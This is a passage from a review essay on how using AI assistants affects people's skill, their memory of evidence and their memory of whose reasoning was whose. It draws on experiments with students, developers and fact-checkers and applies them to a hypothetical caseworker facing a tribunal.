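| Explanation without a recommendation (221 people) | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

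All three forms of AI help improved people's choices while they had it. But people learned from the assistant's explanation only when it came without a recommendation and they had to work out for themselves which meal it supported. A repeat of that experiment with new participants supported the same conclusions. People who enjoy effortful thinking learned more (0.388) than those who enjoy it less (0.255).

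Surprisingly, answering first did not help. These participants made an attempt and then read a correct explanation, which sounds like the kind of practice Trattner expects to work. He treats the result as a limit of his theory, because the assistant gave the explanation with its recommendation, before people knew whether they were right. Some participants may also have been guessing, in which case they had checked nothing. An office that tells staff to decide before they open the assistant's page would be doing much the same thing, and should not assume that it will improve their skill.

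Reaching her own view before seeing the recommendation might still help a caseworker answer a tribunal, because she has to find some reason for that view and can remember it later. Gajos and Mamykina's test could not detect this benefit. They measured general skill by having people judge new meals a few minutes later, and never asked them why they had chosen an earlier one.

### How people use the assistant

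Letting an assistant supply answers can leave people worse off than having no assistant. Trattner describes a randomised experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), in which high-school students practised mathematics with or without a chatbot and later sat an exam without it. Students who had used an unrestricted chatbot did worse than those who had practised without one. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this loss. The exam measured general skill, and nobody asked the students how they had solved a particular practice problem.

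Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar loss among software developers. They gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o, an old model by now, but one that could write the full solution to both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The developers who had used the assistant scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27, and they had not finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think the other group learned from making more errors and having to fix them.

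Screen recordings showed large differences in how developers used the assistant. Four had it write the code. They finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, but scored only 39 per cent on the quiz. Another four repeatedly asked it to find or fix errors. They took 31 minutes and scored 24 per cent. Seven asked only conceptual questions, resolved their errors themselves and averaged 65 per cent. The highest-scoring group, two developers who averaged 86 per cent, also had the assistant write the code, but then questioned it until they understood the result.

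That last comparison fits the research on depth of processing, since developers who received finished code learned very different amounts depending on what they did with it. But Shen and Tamkin did not assign anyone to these ways of working, and the groups are tiny. The two developers who asked follow-up questions might have learned the library anyway.

Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, describes the experiment as testing whether developers understood the code they had just written. The quiz measured general skill with the library, not memory of particular decisions. It covered seven general concepts, and developers answered by reading and debugging code and explaining principles. A developer could get full marks without remembering why she had handled a missing record in a certain way twenty minutes earlier.

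Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, studied how often people asked for help and how much help they got. Their 132 participants solved logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in the right order. They worked alone, then for 20 minutes with or without optional assistance, then alone again. Depending on the group, each request revealed the correct position of one object or three. Each request also reduced the score for a solved puzzle by a fifth of a point.

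Wu and colleagues matched 24 heavy users, who had asked for help on more than 40 per cent of puzzles, with people who had started at a similar level but never asked. Once the assistance was gone, the heavy users took 116 seconds per puzzle and placed 4.15 objects correctly, while their matches took 78 seconds and placed 4.99. Light users did about as well as their own matches. This comparison is weaker than a randomised one, because people who were struggling may have asked for more help, and they might have done badly even if they had never received it.

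The researchers randomised how much information the assistant revealed, and the results are less clear. People whose assistant revealed one position later performed somewhat worse than those with no assistant, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). People whose assistant revealed three positions did no worse on average, but those in this group who started out weaker used the assistant more and fell further behind the stronger participants. They were also slightly more convinced that they had found a strategy for the puzzles. Such confidence would be a poor guide for a tribunal, but the study again measured general skill, and nobody had to explain an earlier solution.

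### Assistance without a cost to skill

Wu and colleagues cite Karny and colleagues (2024) as earlier evidence that AI can improve immediate performance without degrading skill. Skill here again means general skill.

In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) had 628 people decide which exercise to recommend. Some saw a conventional explanation, which listed the points in favour of the AI's choice. Others saw a contrastive explanation, which explained why the AI's choice was better than the one a person would probably have made, as predicted by a separate model. The contrastive explanations improved people's unaided decisions significantly more than the conventional ones did, and decisions made with the AI were equally accurate with either kind.

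Contrast alone does not seem to be enough. Gajos and Mamykina also wrote their explanations as contrasts between the two meals, but people learned nothing extra from them when they came with a recommendation. In the exercise study, people learned less from explanations that compared the AI's choice with a random alternative than from explanations that anticipated the person's own answer, but this difference was only marginally significant. Again, asking people to decide first made no significant difference to what they learned.

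Buçinca and colleagues measured general skill over a short period, so we can't tell from their result whether an explanation would help someone remember a particular case. If the caseworker's page had explained why the physiotherapist's note should count for more than the doctor's letter, she would at least have had to consider the letter, and would have had more to remember at the hearing. But she would have been remembering a comparison the assistant made for her.

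### Remembering the evidence in a case

One experiment comes much closer to the caseworker's task. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to imagine sitting on a city council. A company that had contaminated the local water was offering to address the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had seven documents of varying relevance and trustworthiness, including a leaked cost estimate, a campaign pamphlet and an interview with the company's founder. They had to decide whether to accept the offer and explain their reasoning in an essay.

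Zhi and colleagues randomly assigned participants either 10 or 30 minutes for the task. They also randomly assigned whether participants could use a chatbot that answered questions about the documents during the first third of the task, during the last third, throughout, or not at all. Afterwards, without seeing the documents, participants summarised the main idea of each one they could remember. Each summary earned one point if it was correct and half a point if it was partly correct, for a maximum of seven.

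| Access to the chatbot | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Documents recalled, 10 minutes | Documents recalled, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 1.96 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.85 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 1.94 | 2.56 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.11 | 2.99 |

With only 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who got it at the end, and everyone remembered the documents about equally badly. With 30 minutes, people who began on their own tended to write better essays, although none of the differences between individual groups was statistically significant. People with the chatbot throughout recalled about one document fewer than people without it, which was the clearest memory result. Those who had it only at the start also recalled less, but the evidence for that difference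 was weaker (p < 0.1).

The extra 20 minutes raised recall by 42 per cent among people without the chatbot and by 32 per cent among those who got it late, but made little difference to people who had it from the beginning. Evidently, people who have time to read the evidence do not necessarily take it in. A caseworker with a one-page summary and a free afternoon may still know little about the sixty pages it summarizes.

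People who had the chatbot throughout were also worse at judging whether the documents were trustworthy. With 30 minutes, they judged 34 per cent of the documents correctly, compared with 44 per cent among people without the chatbot. Zhi and colleagues advise caution about this result because the differences were small. It still matters to the appeal because the tribunal wants to know why the caseworker trusted one document over another.

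This experiment comes closest of these to measuring case memory, because it tested what people remembered about the evidence in a decision they had just made. But people can remember a document without remembering what they made of it. Someone might summarise the campaign pamphlet perfectly and have forgotten, or never decided, how much weight it deserved. The recall test also followed the task almost immediately, so it shows what people had taken in but not what they would still remember by the time of an appeal.

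The essays would be an imperfect record of what participants had thought. One participant with late access to the chatbot read the documents, decided, wrote the essay, and then asked the chatbot for the pros and cons "to strengthen my argument". Eight people in the same group had argued only against the company's offer until the chatbot became available. They then added an average of 2.22 arguments for the offer, all of which also appeared in the chatbot's replies. Their finished essays gave reasons on both sides, but a reader could not have told which reasons the writer had worked out and which had come from the chatbot.

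## Remembering whose reasoning it was

Given enough time, the writers of those essays might not be able to tell either. Source memory is memory of where an idea came from, here the person or the AI, while item memory is only memory of having come across the idea before. The caseworker may recognise a reason at once and still be wrong about who thought of it.

Suppose the assistant wrote, in its half-sentence about the doctor's letter, that the letter was two years old. The caseworker read this, found the date in the file, agreed that an old letter deserved less weight, and put the point into the refusal letter in her own words. Six weeks later she tells the tribunal, "I noticed that the letter was two years old." She did weigh the letter's age on the morning of the refusal, so this isn't rationalisation. Her only mistake is saying that she noticed the letter's age, when the assistant had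 pointed it out to her.

Because of that word, the tribunal now believes that she went through the file and independently reached the same view as the assistant, when in fact the assistant picked out the letter's age and she agreed. If the assistant's page had left out a more recent letter from the same doctor, she might well have missed it too, but her testimony would not reveal that.

### How people work out where a thought came from

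In the standard account, from *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993), people infer where a memory came from using its qualities, because memories have no labels that state their origin. *Monitoring what is real* gives the example of someone who remembers hearing a news story but not seeing it, and so attributes it to radio instead of television. Memories of outside events tend to contain more sights, sounds and surroundings than memories of one's own ideas, which tend to contain more traces of the thinking that produced them.

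People also use what seems plausible to judge where a memory came from. As *Source memory for advertisements* explains, someone may decide they read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the paper's politics. A caseworker who prides herself on checking dates will find it easy to believe she spotted this one.

These inferences usually work, but they become unreliable when two sources leave similar traces. The caseworker put her own effort into thinking about the letter's age, checking it and finding words for it. If she later remembers that effort but not the half-sentence that prompted it, she will naturally conclude that the idea was hers. She may make this mistake even if she still remembers the reason, because people need more complete information to identify a source than to recognise an item, as Tanyas, Liss and Kuhlmann (2024) point out in *Information accumulation on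 the item versus source test of source monitoring*.

Perfect and Stark (2012), in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, produced this kind of error with students in groups of four. The students took turns suggesting new uses for everyday objects such as a brick. Right afterwards, they wrote down three ways to improve each idea in half of the group's list, imagined the ideas in another quarter, and did nothing more with the rest. A week later, they were asked to list the ideas they had suggested themselves and told not to guess.

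The 27 students who finished the experiment wrongly claimed as their own an average of about 1.4 ideas from each quarter they had improved, compared with 0.5 from the quarter they had imagined and 0.3 from the quarter they had left alone. In a second experiment, 29 students suggested improvements to their university and city, and the averages were 1.6, 0.7 and 0.6. Perfect and Stark argue that people make this error because improving an idea takes the same sort of thinking as having one. They report that in earlier experiments the error persisted even when people could earn money by avoiding it, and became more common with delay.

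This complicates the case for having staff work harder on an assistant's recommendations. In the first experiment, students also remembered more of their own ideas if they had improved or imagined them. Likewise, if the caseworker rewrites the assistant's argument and adds a point about the physiotherapist, she will probably remember the argument better, but she may be more likely to think she came up with it.

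### When the other source is a chatbot

In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) tested people's source memory after they had worked with AI. They recruited 200 adults in the United States and Britain and analysed the answers of 184, most of whom used AI tools at least several times a week.

Each participant worked on eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. They first came up with five ideas per problem, each one to three keywords long, and then wrote a sentence about each of the 40. At both stages they alternated between working alone and using a GPT-4.1 mini chatbot. When they used the chatbot, they had to paste in its text and could edit it only by deleting.

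About a week later, participants saw 60 sentences, each with the problem it addressed. Forty were from their first session. The other 20 were new sentences, eight about problems they had worked on and 12 about problems they had not. Participants said whether they remembered working on each sentence. If they did, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI support, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI support. They rated their confidence in both answers from 0 ("very unsure") to 100 ("very sure"). They did not see the original keywords again. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the study was about remembering their earlier work.

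Participants recognised 87 per cent of the sentences from their first session. They also claimed to remember 18 per cent of the distractors about new problems and 39 per cent of those about familiar problems, even though the researchers had added distinctive details to the latter, such as a genetically modified kelp called AquaClean. A caseworker who has handled dozens of similar claims might just as sincerely remember a consideration that never arose in the claim in question.

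The table gives estimates from Zindulka and colleagues' statistical model, in which recognition comes out higher than in the raw figures.

| How the participant worked | Remembered working on it | Right about who had the idea | Right about who wrote the sentence | Confidence about the idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea and sentence without AI | 98% | 92% | 92% | 85 |
| Idea with AI, sentence without | 97% | 38% | 79% | 80 |
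| Idea without AI, sentence with | 95% | 64% | 80% | 80 |
| Idea and sentence with AI | 88% | 79% | 89% | 79 |

When participants had taken an idea from the chatbot but written the sentence themselves, they correctly remembered where the idea came from only 38 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. Their usual mistake was to claim the idea as their own. The caseworker did something very similar when she put the assistant's point about the letter into her own words.

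People also credited the chatbot with ideas that were their own. When they had thought of the idea and the chatbot had written the sentence, they correctly remembered whose idea it was 64 per cent of the time. A caseworker who thinks of a reason herself and has the assistant draft the refusal letter might later wrongly tell a tribunal that she simply went along with the assistant.

### Why mixed work was hardest

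In the second session, participants saw a sentence about an idea and had to judge where the idea came from. If they had done both steps alone, or both with the chatbot, anything that helped them remember who wrote the sentence also helped them identify who had the idea. In mixed work, where one came from the participant and the other from the chatbot, the same clue misled them. This would make both kinds of mixed work difficult, but it doesn't explain why people did so much worse with the chatbot's ideas than with their own. Perfect and Stark's explanation may help explain the difference. Writing a sentence about someone else's idea takes thought, and people may later mistake that thought for the origin of the idea.

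Guessing also played a part. Zindulka and colleagues fitted a model in which a person who recognises a sentence remembers the source of the idea with probability $s$, and otherwise guesses "with AI" with probability $\beta$. The probability of correctly claiming an idea of one's own is then

$$s + (1-s)(1-\beta)$$

They estimated $s$ at 0.39 and $\beta$ at 0.43, which gives 0.39 + 0.61 × 0.57, or about 0.74. By these estimates, people would be right about the source of nearly three-quarters of their own ideas but would remember it for only two-fifths. For sentences, $s$ was higher, at 0.62, and people who had forgotten the source tended to guess that the chatbot had been involved. These numbers are rough because the model averages over all four ways of working and does not fully capture how answers varied from item to item.

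Even 0.39 may overstate how well participants remembered the source. More than half said that style, such as tone, grammar and whether the English was British or American, could help them identify it. Someone who attributes a sentence to the chatbot because of its American spelling has inferred the source without remembering it. Zindulka and colleagues reply that people in other studies could identify AI-generated text only 50 to 55 per cent of the time, whereas their participants correctly attributed 80 to 90 per cent of sentences. But people know their own style better than a stranger's, so the comparison does not rule out that participants used such clues.

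Suggesting ways to clean up the oceans is also very different from judging a benefits claim. Participants did not have to weigh conflicting evidence or decide whether to accept a recommendation, and nobody asked why they preferred one idea to another. They also had each sentence in front of them when they answered, whereas the tribunal wants the caseworker to give the account herself. The experiment shows that within a week, people can lose track of who supplied an idea they still recognise, but it can't show whether the caseworker would remember how she interpreted the doctor's letter.

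Evaluating a recommendation might produce fewer such errors. If the caseworker had objected to something on the assistant's page, she might remember the objection, and therefore which view was hers. Zindulka and colleagues expect people to keep better track of their own contributions in tasks that demand personal reasoning, and to confuse sources more when they summarise or paraphrase. The caseworker's task had elements of both, because she was reasoning about a summary.

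### Quoting a text is not recalling the reasons

Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) studied whether people could quote their own essays and felt that the essays were theirs in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*. Fifty-four participants wrote essays in three groups of 18, using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tool. ChatGPT users had trouble quoting their essays accurately and reported the least ownership of them, while people who wrote unaided reported the most. According to the study's project page, participants had written these essays only minutes earlier. The page also describes the study as preliminary and says it had not been peer reviewed as of June 2025.

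Only 18 people took part in a fourth session, where those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had worked unaided used it. This session might have shown whether poor recall continues once people stop using the assistant, but the results are unclear. *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original paper describes the former ChatGPT users as quoting more accurately than the other group in one place and less accurately in another.

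Stanković and colleagues calculate that a study of this design needs about 159 participants. They also suggest that ChatGPT's sentences may be harder to quote because they are more complex. People who used a search engine quoted about as well as people who used nothing, so outside help alone did not seem to make quoting harder. Stanković and colleagues note that ChatGPT users may have claimed less ownership of their essays because they had written less of them.

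A tribunal would learn little about the reasons behind the refusal letter from hearing the caseworker quote it perfectly. She could also forget every sentence of it and still remember that she distrusted the doctor's letter because it was old. Kosmyna and colleagues did ask participants about their arguments, which is much closer to what a tribunal wants to know, but Stanković and colleagues point out that the study reported no results for that question.

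The low sense of ownership may be more informative than the quotations. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students using ChatGPT likewise attributed only 45 per cent of their submitted code to themselves, compared with 81 per cent among students without AI. Of the students using ChatGPT, 38 per cent named it as the primary author. So people seem quite ready to credit an AI while the work is fresh, but Zindulka and colleagues' participants were much less accurate a week later. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but if asked on the afternoon of the refusal, the caseworker would probably have given a better answer about whose point it was.

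### Do people know how much they have kept?

The caseworker's faulty memory might do less harm if she knew it was faulty, but people often overestimate what they can explain. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked students to rate how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The students rated their understanding lower after trying to write out, step by step, how some of the devices worked. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth, and found it again in other groups of students. The drop was much smaller or absent for facts, procedures and film plots.

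People who try to name a capital city find out immediately whether they can, but they may mistake a general sense of how things fit together for the ability to explain them. The caseworker's answer to the tribunal includes both facts and explanations. She can easily tell whether she remembers that the letter was old. But she may feel sure that she could explain why its age mattered more than the doctor's long acquaintance with his patient, until someone asks her to.

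Outside help can inflate this confidence further. Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Keil reported in 2015 that people who had looked up explanations online, such as how a zip works, were then more confident than people who had not searched that they could explain unrelated subjects without help. The searches could hardly have taught them about those subjects. Emmaline Eliseev and Elizabeth Marsh replicated the effect in 2023, and also found that searching raised people's confidence more than reading the same explanations without searching for them.

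These experiments tested general knowledge, and none of the participants had to account for an earlier decision. Zindulka and colleagues' participants had to judge their memory of earlier work, and they were overconfident too. At the end of the second session, they estimated how often they had identified sources correctly. Their estimates were on average 12 per cent too high for ideas and 6 per cent too high for sentences, so someone who was right about ideas 70 per cent of the time would have estimated about 78 per cent. Participants who gave higher estimates for ideas were not significantly more accurate.

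### What confidence is worth at a hearing

Confidence was still of some use when participants had both come up with an idea and written about it alone. They were about 11 points more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. When they had done one step alone and the other with the chatbot, they were almost equally confident in right and wrong answers. When they had written up the chatbot's ideas, their average confidence was 80, although most of their answers were wrong.

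A tribunal therefore needs to know how the caseworker used the assistant before it can decide how much weight to give her certainty. If it can find out only by asking her, it is relying on the same source memory it wants to test. It should also ask exactly what she is certain of. She may be right that she considered the letter's age but wrong that she noticed it before the assistant did. Asking her to set out her reasoning before she says how well she remembers it would help, since the attempt may show her what is missing.

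Eyewitness research gives a reason not to dismiss confidence altogether. In a 2017 review, John Wixted and Gary Wells concluded that witnesses who are highly confident at a first, properly conducted identification are usually right, but that their confidence by trial is a much poorer guide to accuracy. The caseworker faces a similar difficulty, although recognising a face is different from remembering a reason. Nobody asked her on the day whose point it was or how sure she felt, and by the hearing she may have repeated "I noticed" to a supervisor and a lawyer.

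Her certainty would count for more if the assistant's page were found and did not mention the letter's age, because she could not have taken the point from that page. She might still have found the letter's age in the file the night before the hearing.

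## What delay does, and what removal does

The caseworker goes to the hearing six weeks after the refusal and without the assistant. If she explains her decision poorly, either the delay or the missing assistant could be the cause. The office would want to know which, because it could shorten the delay by asking staff for their reasons sooner, or make up for the missing assistant by keeping a copy of every page it produces.

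To separate the effects of delay and removal, a researcher has to vary both how long people wait before the test and whether they still have the assistant. Most researchers have taken the assistant away and tested people within minutes. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) did this with arithmetic and reading problems. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) used a game played with discs, and *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) asked people about a problem they had just tried to diagnose.

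Fewer studies have measured people's performance after a delay. *Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) tested people's fact-checking after ten days. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) tested people three times over four weeks. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) analysed several years of results from supervised mathematics tests.

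| | Test straight away | Test after a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant present | Judgements made with the assistant's help in Liu and colleagues, Churina and colleagues and Rani and colleagues | None that returned people to cases they had judged earlier |
| Assistant absent | Liu and colleagues; *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*; *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*; *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (first quiz); Rani and colleagues (end of each session); Shen and Tamkin; Wu and colleagues; Gajos and Mamykina; Zhi and colleagues | *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (second quiz, 48 hours); Zindulka and colleagues (a week); Churina and colleagues (ten days); Rani and colleagues (start of the second and third sessions, two weeks after the last); Rismanchian and colleagues (interval unknown)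 |

None of these studies let people go back to earlier cases with the assistant after a delay. Rani and colleagues gave people the chatbot again in later sessions, but to discuss new items. If people do well with an assistant today and badly without it ten days later, the drop could come from the delay or from not having the assistant. To measure the effect of delay alone, a researcher can compare an early and a late test, both taken without the assistant.

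### How memory fades

Hermann Ebbinghaus published the first forgetting curve in 1885, using himself as the only subject. He memorised lists of meaningless syllables and measured how much time he saved when he relearned them later. After 20 minutes he saved 58 per cent of the original time, after a day 34 per cent, and after a month 21 per cent. In 2015, Jaap Murre and Joeri Dros repeated the procedure and found a very similar curve. People forget quickly at first and then more slowly, so the caseworker might lose more in the first two days than in the last two weeks before the hearing.

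People remember meaningful material for longer than syllables, but some parts of it fade sooner than others. In 1990, Walter Kintsch and colleagues tested people's memory of short texts at delays of up to four days. After four days, people had forgotten the exact wording and some of what the texts stated, but they remembered the situations the texts described almost as well as at the start. Psychologists call this general meaning the gist.

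At the hearing, the caseworker may therefore still remember that the claimant's medical evidence looked weak but have forgotten that the doctor's letter was two years old. The tribunal needs that detail. As she forgets, her honest answers will sound more and more like those of someone who never handled the claim.

### Why an earlier question matters

Recalling something also changes how well a person remembers it later. In Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke's *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006), students read short prose passages, then either reread a passage or wrote down as much of it as they could remember, without being told what they had missed. Each student took a final recall test five minutes, two days or a week later.

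| Final test | Recalled after reading twice | Recalled after reading once and taking a test |
|---|---|---|
| After 5 minutes | 81% | 75% |
| After 2 days | 54% | 68% |
| After a week | 42% | 56% |

Rereading helped more when the final test came almost immediately, but taking an earlier test helped more when the final test came days later. In a second experiment, students who had only reread a passage were more confident of remembering it than students who had practised recalling it, but they remembered less a week later.

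If a supervisor asks the caseworker for her reasons on the afternoon of the refusal, this may therefore help her remember them later, but mainly the ones she manages to recall at the time. In 1994, Michael Anderson, Robert Bjork and Elizabeth Bjork found that when people practised recalling some items from a category, such as certain fruits, the other items in it became harder to recall twenty minutes later. It is less clear how long this effect lasts. If the supervisor asks only about the physiotherapist's note, the caseworker may rehearse what she thought of the note and later find it harder to recall what she thought of the letter.

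Early questions also complicate research, because testing people once changes their memories before the second test. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, for example, students who had worked without AI averaged 0.53 on a quiz immediately after a programming session and 0.52 two days later, while those who had used ChatGPT averaged 0.41 and then 0.39.

Neither group could use AI for either quiz, so only the delay changed between quizzes. The gap between the groups was there from the start and hardly grew, which suggests that the ChatGPT users had learned less, not that they forgot faster. This fits another result from the first day, when 85 per cent of the students without AI could accurately recall a line of their code straight after the session, compared with 48 per cent of the ChatGPT users. But scores barely changed in two days, which is unusual, and the first quiz may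 have slowed forgetting in both groups. A tribunal would usually question someone who had not had that practice.

### Removing the assistant without warning

Liu and colleagues ran three experiments with almost no delay and 1,222 participants in total. In the first, people solved fifteen problems with fractions. About half of them had an assistant based on GPT-5 for the first twelve. The researchers had given the assistant each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone solved the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and they knew that wrong answers carried no penalty and that their pay did not depend on their score.

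The second experiment repeated the first with some improvements, and the third used reading comprehension questions. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result for people who had used the assistant, then the result for people who never had it. The last column is calculated from the two columns before it.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved | Skipped | Solved, of problems attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
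| 1. Fractions | 307 | 57% / 73% | 20% / 11% | 71% / 82% |
| 2. Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | 79% / 83% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | 83% / 90% |

People who had used the assistant solved significantly fewer problems in all three experiments. They also skipped more, though in the second experiment this difference was not significant (p = 0.24).

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. Someone weak at fractions could solve three by copying from the assistant. The exclusions removed 41 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it, so more weak participants remained in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on an unaided pretest. They also gave the comparison group a sidebar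 of worked solutions and removed it before the final problems, so both groups lost an aid. The difference in problems solved shrank from 16 percentage points to 6.

A low score in these experiments may reflect less effort rather than less ability, because a skipped problem counts as unsolved even if the person could have solved it. Liu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that quick answers from an assistant change people's sense of how long a task should take, and that people who never struggle alone do not find out what they can do.

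The last column of the table excludes skipped problems, which makes the gaps smaller but does not eliminate them. It is still an imperfect measure of ability, because people may skip the problems they find hardest, which raises their scores on the rest, or enter careless answers instead of skipping.

The same ambiguity would arise if people had to account for past decisions. A participant in an online study who types "can't remember" may have forgotten or may have quickly given up. The caseworker has stronger reasons to try because she faces a tribunal and her professional reputation is at stake. Reduced persistence may therefore matter less at her hearing than in an experiment that pays a fixed fee.

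How people used the assistant seems to have mattered, as it did for Shen and Tamkin's programmers. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of AI users said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65 per cent of the problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, almost the same as people without the assistant. The few who said they had ignored it solved 89 per cent. The groups scored similarly on the pretest, but it had only three easy problems, and people chose for themselves how to use the assistant.

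Other studies did not find that removing the AI did harm. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, participants proposed the root cause of a problem, some of them with AI. They then answered questions about the task and their proposed cause without AI. Earlier AI use did not appear to make their answers worse, and it modestly improved those of less educated participants. These questions are closer to the tribunal's than a new fraction problem is, because they concern a case the participants had just worked on. But the participants answered immediately, and the study measured how well they performed, not whether their answers matched what they had been thinking.

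*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* reports no reliable overall gain or loss in performance once players no longer had AI. People who did better with the assistant tended to do worse without it (correlation −0.31, 97 people). Players who had used AI rated their unassisted performance as more successful than the comparison group rated its own, although they had not reliably played better. The AI users who thought aloud in at least 40 per cent of their turns beat the comparison group by an average of 1.78 discs per game, but they may simply have been more reflective players.

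### Ten days later

Churina and colleagues built a fact-checking system called Althea and tested what people retained after using it. They randomly assigned 640 adults in the United States to three groups. One group saw a summary with a suggested verdict and its sources. Another explored the evidence with Althea, for instance by checking a source's record or comparing arguments for and against a claim. The third read unrelated news. Participants judged whether the evidence supported each claim, refuted it or was insufficient. One true claim was that the language-learning company Duolingo had apologised for calling J. K. Rowling "mean" in a German lesson.

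About ten days later, participants judged five of the same claims and five new ones without Althea. Nobody had told them in the meantime which of their answers were right. The researchers later recruited another 321 people, who checked claims for themselves in the first session and judged only the new claims in the second. The table covers people who completed both sessions.

| Group | First session | Same claims, ten days later | New claims, ten days later |
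|---|---|---|---|
| Summary with a verdict | 85.2% | 57.5% | 60.8% |
| Guided exploration | 84.1% | 58.3% | 58.7% |
| Unrelated news | 58.2% | 49.3% | 61.4% |
| Own search | 75.8% | Not tested | 77.1% |

In the first session, people who used Althea were about 26 points more accurate than those who read unrelated news. Ten days later, they were only eight or nine points ahead on the same claims, having lost about two-thirds of their advantage. They had no advantage on new claims, so they had evidently learned something about particular claims without getting better at judging others.

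Forgetting the system's verdicts explains at most part of the decline. People who read unrelated news had no verdicts to forget, yet they became nine points less accurate on the same claims. Churina and colleagues point out that repetition alone can make a claim seem truer, and most of the claims were false. The decline in the Althea groups also combines the effects of delay and removal, because people first judged the claims with Althea's findings fresh in their minds and later judged them without Althea. Giving people Althea again after ten days would have helped separate the two effects.

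The group whose members did their own searching performed much better on new claims than the other groups. Churina and colleagues think unaided practice is more likely to bring lasting improvement than either form of help from Althea, which fits the research on generating answers for oneself. But they acknowledge that this group's scores may have held steady only because its members worked without Althea in both sessions, while the other two groups practised with it and were tested without it. This comparison is also the weakest in the experiment, because the researchers did not randomise the group together with the others, and only 45.8 per cent of its members came back for the second session, compared with 67 to 75 per cent in the other groups. Those who returned were somewhat better educated and better off than those who did not. They were also slightly more accurate in the first session,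 though that difference could easily be chance.

The researchers tried to allow for the missing people by assuming that the low return rate had mostly removed weak performers. They discarded enough of the best scores to match the return rate in each of the other groups. The average then fell from 77 per cent to between 63 and 67 per cent, which was still higher than the other groups' averages, but the difference was no longer significant. The advantage would have disappeared if the people who did not return had averaged between 43 and 48 per cent.

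It is also unclear how much of their searching these people did unaided. Their instructions allowed any websites or tools they would normally use, which for some may have included a chatbot, and nobody recorded which ones they chose.

If working actively with evidence helps people remember more, the result for guided exploration is surprising. These participants used an average of four of Althea's five checking strategies, compared with about three in the summary group, but were no more accurate ten days later. The number of strategies a person used also did not predict later accuracy. One possible reason is that Althea still did most of the checking. The paper describes this version as withholding a verdict in one place and as giving one after people had reviewed the evidence in another, so the result does not show what happens when people have to reach a conclusion alone.

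### What fell over four weeks

People often cite Rani and colleagues as showing that people became worse at spotting fake news after using AI. Their participants attended sessions in weeks 0, 2 and 4. In each, they first judged four headlines, each paired with an image, without help. Two of the pairs were real and two were fabricated. They then discussed the same four pairs with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged them again. Finally, they judged four new pairs without help.

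The conversations raised accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. The decline that later papers cite is on the new pairs in the last part of the session, where participants were 15.3 points less accurate in week 4 than in week 0. Participants judged these pairs minutes after talking to the chatbot, so the figure does not measure what they had lost after four weeks away from it. Almost all of the decline was on fabricated items, where accuracy fell by about 13 points every two weeks, and accuracy on real items hardly changed.

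The first part of each later session is a better test of delay and removal together, because people had not used the study's chatbot for two weeks. Compared with week 0, accuracy in that part was 3.4 points higher in week 2 and 6.8 points lower in week 4. Neither change was significant, so there is no clear evidence that participants got better or worse between sessions. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the week 4 change ran from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7.

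Later descriptions tend to omit this distinction. Churina and colleagues refer to "a significant decline in unassisted detection four weeks later", which sounds like a test that followed a four-week gap. Trattner says more cautiously that unaided accuracy on new claims fell over four weeks, and notes that the study had no comparison group. A reader could still easily conclude from this that people's skill had declined while they were away from the chatbot.

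The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether the chatbot caused the decline. People who judged news for four weeks without AI might also have grown bored or found the later items harder. Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or fatigue explains at least part of the decline. Of the 105 people who began the study, 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks, leaving 67 in the analysis.

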